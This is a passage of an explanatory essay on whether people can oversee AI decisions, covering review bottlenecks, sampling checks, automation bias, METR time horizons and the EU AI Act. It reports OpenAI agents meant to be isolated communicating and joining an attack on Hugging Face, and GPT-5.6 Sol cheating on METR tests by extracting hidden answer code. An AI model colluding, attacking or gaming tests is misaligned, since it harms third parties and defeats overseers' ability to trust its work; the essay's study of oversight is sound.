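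Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers undid about the same share of changes after they had gone into the product, and AI-written code was no more likely to need a quick repair. He and colleagues caution that these measures can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of the AI tools and many of its projects were new.

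Evidence from open-source software supports this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of submissions with no sign of AI use, and this share stayed steady from early 2024. For contributors whose work shows heavy automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the share fell from about 50 per cent to below 30. Their submissions were already getting less review before AI agents were common, so automation can explain only the later part of the fall. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most submissions written jointly by a person and an AI closed without explicit review.

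### 70,000 messages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another communicated during a test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents over five days. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. At 20 seconds for each item, reading them all would take

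70,000 × 20 seconds = 1,400,000 seconds ≈ 390 hours

That is almost ten weeks of full-time work. At the usual speed, a person reads about 80 words in twenty seconds, so this estimate leaves little time for reading long files or working out how messages relate to each other.

People can follow this much text if enough of them share the work, which isn't true of a price crash that lasts half a second. Ten people reading eight hours a day could have kept up with the messages over the five days. The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which would be 144 hours between them at eight hours a day. They also had about 1,300 extremely long records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. METR says its team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

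### Military decisions

*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column published in The Straits Times, describes military AI systems that greatly increase the number of possible targets and cut the time from finding one to striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds. In April 2024 The Guardian quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system proposed, and dealt with dozens a day. The Israeli military replied that its rules required analysts to examine every target independently.

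How long leaders have to respond to a nuclear launch depends mainly on the missile's flight time. Sandberg puts this at about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington, which is just enough for a telephone call between leaders, but only 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. Faster computing can give people more of that time to decide. If a warning system takes one minute instead of three to establish whether a launch is real, a leader in Delhi has four minutes to decide instead of two.

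### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which a person spends one hour reviewing the result. A machine then takes over the other nine hours of work and does it 100 times faster, in 5.4 minutes. The whole job now takes 65.4 minutes, which is about 9 times faster than before. Amdahl's law, which came up earlier as a limit on using many processors at once, gives the general formula:

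overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part became. With p = 0.9, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 10, because the hour of review remains.

| Speed of the machine's part | Total time | Overall speed-up | Share of time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 hours | 1 | 10% |
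| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 9.2 | 92% |
| Infinitely fast | 1 hour | 10 | 100% |

The last column shows why there is pressure to drop the review. In the original job, skipping it would have saved a tenth of the time. With the machine 100 times faster, skipping it cuts the job from 65 minutes to 5, although the review is as useful as before. A manager who thought an hour's review well worth doing in a ten-hour job may feel differently when it makes up nearly all of her customers' wait.

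Hiring more reviewers helps with volume but not with delay. Ten reviewers can handle ten jobs at once, but each job still takes 65 minutes. The software company reduced both problems by using an automated check instead of human review for many changes.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that a force which keeps a person at the point of decision can't match an opponent that doesn't. Its best evidence comes from an industry tracker of the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A company that takes a week to approve a repair is now too slow, but one that takes an hour may still be in time. The figures therefore support quick human review more strongly than they support having none.

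### Slow processes and scarce data

When the slow part of a job is physical, a human decision adds little time. Suppose planning a dam takes a year and building it takes five. If AI cuts the planning to a day, the project still takes five years, and a week spent reviewing the plan lengthens it by less than half a per cent. The same is true of most factories, railways and drug trials.

Testing can be slow even for software. Sandberg notes that the time needed to find a fault depends on how often it appears. If a fault in a self-driving car appears once in 10,000 hours of driving, one car would need about 10,000 hours to reveal it. A hundred cars would need about 100 hours each, but a faster processor would not shorten the test.

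Many decisions likewise have to wait for data. Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a new payment page raises the share of visitors who buy something from 10 to 12 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, about 3,800 people have to see each version. With 500 visitors a day, that takes about 15 days, so analysing the results in a millisecond instead of a second would not noticeably speed up the decision.

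The shop could decide after one day instead, with a much higher risk of choosing the worse page. Sandberg suggests that how much uncertainty people will accept may be the real limit on how fast they can decide. Traders often accept a lot of uncertainty. In October 2013 the Israeli military posted a message on Twitter recalling the Yom Kippur War 40 years earlier, and the price of oil jumped because some traders took it for news. Rereading the message would have exposed the mistake, but a trader who stopped to check would have traded later than those who didn't. Once the price was moving, even someone who knew the truth could lose money by betting against the other traders.

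## Whether people can direct decisions they cannot check one by one

Someone who has no time to check every trade, message or line of code may still have time to tell machines what to do. At 10 bits per second, a person conveys 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day. If each character carries one bit, that is about 58,000 words, which is plenty to state goals, rules and exceptions.

### One rule for 100,000 refunds

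Suppose an online shop receives 100,000 complaints a year about late deliveries. A manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 278 hours. She could instead type "Refund any order under $50 that arrives more than a week late", which is 61 characters and takes a fast typist about six seconds. Software can then apply the rule to every complaint. The decisions contain up to 100,000 bits, one for each yes or no, but the manager supplies only about 60. The rest comes from the shop's records of prices and delivery dates.

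Directing a task usually takes fewer bits than executing it, because an instruction specifies only the general course of action and whoever carries it out gets the details elsewhere.

Inspecting the results is much harder, because one language model writing 100 tokens per second produces text about 20 times as fast as a person can read.

Researchers at OpenAI already direct more work than they could do themselves. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the company's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher each day, up from half a workday. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

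### How an executive manages it

The head of a company with 5,000 employees can't check all their work, but few people conclude that she has lost control. Her example is the best argument that people can direct decisions while exchanging little information with those who make them, although she relies on help that a person directing machines may not have.

Her staff share so much context with her that, like Lawrence's couple with the kettle, they need very few bits to understand each other. If she asks someone to sort out the Leeds order by Friday, he knows which customer she means, roughly how much he may spend and that he may not bribe anyone. Language models have read enough about business to supply much of this context, but they can still guess wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra solves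 extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

Employees can also be fired or imprisoned for breaking the rules. A program has nothing comparable to lose, so the law has to hold someone else responsible for what it does.

Finally, the executive can have someone check a sample. If 1 per cent of the shop's refunds are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one wrong refund 95 per cent of the time:

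1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

At a minute each, 300 checks take five hours, and the same number would be enough if the shop made 100 million refunds. However, a sample of 300 has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 refunds. If that mistake could empty the company's bank account, the manager needs to limit the size of payments in advance.

Sampling also works only if the checker can recognise a mistake and the checked work is like the rest. METR (2026) found a problem with the second condition when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Such work can pass inspection without showing that the model can do the job, or will do it honestly when nobody is checking. People cheat on inspections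 too, but 5,000 copies of one model might all cheat in the same way, which 5,000 employees seldom do.

### Choosing from a list of four

Even a person who makes the final choice may have little influence over the result. Suppose 4,096 people apply for a job, software picks four of them, and a recruiter chooses one of the four without considering anyone else. Selecting one applicant from 4,096 takes 12 bits, because 2¹² is 4,096. The software's shortlist accounts for 10 of those bits, and the recruiter's choice accounts for 2.

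If the software ranks the four and she picks the top name nine times in ten, her share is smaller still. With her other choices spread evenly over the remaining three, the entropy of her decision is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 4.91 ≈ 0.63 bits

The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article by the technology executive Tony Bader, describes the same situation in lending and purchasing. A signature records who was accountable, but the software may already have ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default. Bader argues that managers' oversight is only ceremonial if they have to defend every departure from the software's advice. He wants companies to make it practical for staff to disagree, and to record what their systems filtered out.

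Ministers have long faced a similar problem with civil servants who put one sensible option between two absurd ones. A minister can ask another department for its own list of options, and the recruiter could review a few randomly chosen applicants the software rejected. If she would have shortlisted several of them, the software is not doing what she wants.

She can also take back some of the 10 bits by setting rules for the filter. Suppose she requires a nursing licence, which one applicant in 16 has. That cuts the field from 4,096 to 256, which settles 4 bits. The software settles 6 more by cutting 256 to four, and she settles the last 2 by choosing among those four. She now settles 6 of the 12 bits, though she still looks at only four applicants.

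The number of bits doesn't measure how much a choice matters. Her 2-bit choice among the four finalists makes no difference to the employer if all of them would do the job equally well, but it matters a great deal if one of them is a fraud.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system performed separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

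They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

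Both patterns appeared in one of the experiments. People had to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds, with advice from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about the birds in 0.19 × 0.27, or 5 per cent, of cases. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would then be right 95 per cent of the time, and the participants came close. The same calculation gives 88 per cent for the hotel reviews, but people did worse than if they had accepted the AI's answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

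Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, and reports a similar pattern across 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons contributed to the second figure, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks.

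Both reviews also set a demanding standard by comparing against whichever did better in the experiment, the people or the software. An organisation may not know in advance which that will be. Still, the results give little support to the common assumption that a person with the final say will correct the machine's mistakes without adding new ones.

A simple calculation shows why the same reviewer can help with a weak system and do harm with a strong one. Suppose she catches half of the system's errors but also wrongly overrules 3 per cent of its correct decisions:

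| System's error rate | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |

She is equally careful in all three rows. Once the system's error rate drops below about 6 per cent, her review increases the number of errors. The review could still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are much more serious than the ones she adds.

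People and AI may do better when they divide a task than when both do all of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that divided the work did better, but this compared different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the result. The 2024 review found more promising results for creating things such as text and images than for choosing among fixed options, though the average gain on creative tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

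### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases is especially prone to errors of omission.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 40 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had made 12 of these suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

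Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public made an identification and then saw advice from an AI. They switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Making people commit to an answer before they see the advice is known to reduce over-reliance, which probably helps explain the low figures.

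*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that some laboratory results exaggerate automation bias. Nine of the studies it covers found the bias and four didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to get through it quickly. Studies of experts doing something like their real work found weaker bias or none. But the radiologists reading mammograms were experts too, and they still showed the bias, which is a reason not to rely too much on this pattern.

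The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work. An office creates the same conditions when it requires a written justification for overruling the software but not for agreeing with it.

### Chess teams

Chess was once the standard example of people and machines doing better together. In the Freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, players could use any programs they liked. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan reports in *Human-Computer Complementarity* that people coordinating several programs outperformed the same programs playing alone, judging by both the results and his analysis of the quality of the moves. The best programs could already beat the best human players by then, so people were improving the play of programs stronger than themselves.

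Regan expected people and computers to complement each other for decades. In chess, people have been able to help less as the programs have improved. Correspondence players may consult programs and take days over a move, and at the top level they now draw nearly all their games. If both programs find moves good enough to draw, a person can seldom improve on them and can easily choose worse ones, like the reviewer in the last row of the table.

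Human help won't necessarily disappear from every field at the same rate. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, and a program can play millions of practice games, but few decisions in government or business share these features.

### A week's work, half the time

METR has the best-known measure of how much AI systems can do without help. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's speed. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

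METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), relays METR's results for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, which makes β about 0.8. Extending the curve to higher success rates gives

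| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations and could be far off, but they show how much the answer depends on the reliability someone needs. A 50% success rate is often good enough for a programmer who can test the result and try again, but it would be useless for deciding which patients need surgery.

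Newer models have much longer horizons, which are harder to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate for that model ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. METR considered none of these values reliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take a person 16 hours or more.

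METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

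Agents do less well on real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of its researchers' tasks of that length unaided, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 per cent. The comparable horizon is therefore nearer three hours than a week. OpenAI's staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that at 80 per cent reliability the gap between real work and extrapolations of METR's chart widened between June and October.

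### Success and judgment

Part of the gap comes from the kind of task that METR can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's warning that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". The tasks in the original study also involved no other agents, and few had heavy penalties for mistakes.

The November update included some tests of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But the designs were improving. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

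In these tests, qualified people could more or less agree on what was good. Models may well overtake people at this sort of judgment, as they have at many tasks with clear answers. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, but one of them told the company he was not at all sure this would last.

Other decisions have no agreed standard, such as whether to flood a village for cheaper electricity. A model that can do a week of engineering work could design the dam and estimate its output, and engineers could score both, but nobody can score the decision to build it in the same way. The model might help by finding a site that both sides prefer. If the residents still disagree, though, being able to do longer tasks doesn't give the model authority to decide for them.

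### Who has to be able to say no

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice faults, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. The Article also names automation bias as something overseers must be able to stay aware of. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

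The Article scales the required oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and setting, and doesn't require a person to approve every result. A company may therefore be able to comply with a combination of monitoring, limits and a stop button.

These rules were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

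In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) objects that nobody has explained exactly how companies should comply or who the overseer should be. She mentions a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. A company could therefore assign a person to every check on its AI and still have AI doing the checking.

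Requiring people to be aware of automation bias may not help much either. A Financial Times column in The Straits Times notes that many people trust machines even after a warning. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30 per cent of participants let a partly self-driving car crash into an object.

Suppose a welfare office uses a model that weighs 300 facts about each claim, and an officer has to sign every decision. She cannot judge whether the model weighed the facts correctly. Requiring her signature could still be useful. She might notice that the file belongs to a different person with the same name, an error the model could not detect. The claimant has someone to complain to, and the office keeps staff who know how to decide a claim if the system fails. Most importantly, people keep the legal power to refuse and can use it if they later learn that the model is faulty.

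Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* calls for people to keep practical control of AI companies and other institutions, "not just in name but in actual fact". Its author works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. That position supports human authority, but it also counts against human approval that has no effect on the decision.

The signature can also do harm. It slows every decision and, by the arithmetic above, may add errors. It can mislead the public into thinking someone has checked. The Financial Times column argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than no control, since people who know there is none may demand other safeguards. If the model makes a disastrous mistake, the officer may take the blame for something she couldn't have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

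The office could give its staff decisions they can assess without understanding how the model weighs 300 facts. The officer could confirm that each file is complete and belongs to the right person. A colleague could decide appeals from the beginning, without seeing the model's recommendation. The head of the office could have people who know the rules check 300 random decisions each month, and suspend the system if too many were wrong.

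The people checking decisions on claims would need to stay good at deciding claims themselves, or their checks would gradually become less useful. Airlines face the same difficulty with pilots, who now spend much of their time supervising automation. They train pilots in how the automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand now and then so that they don't forget how.
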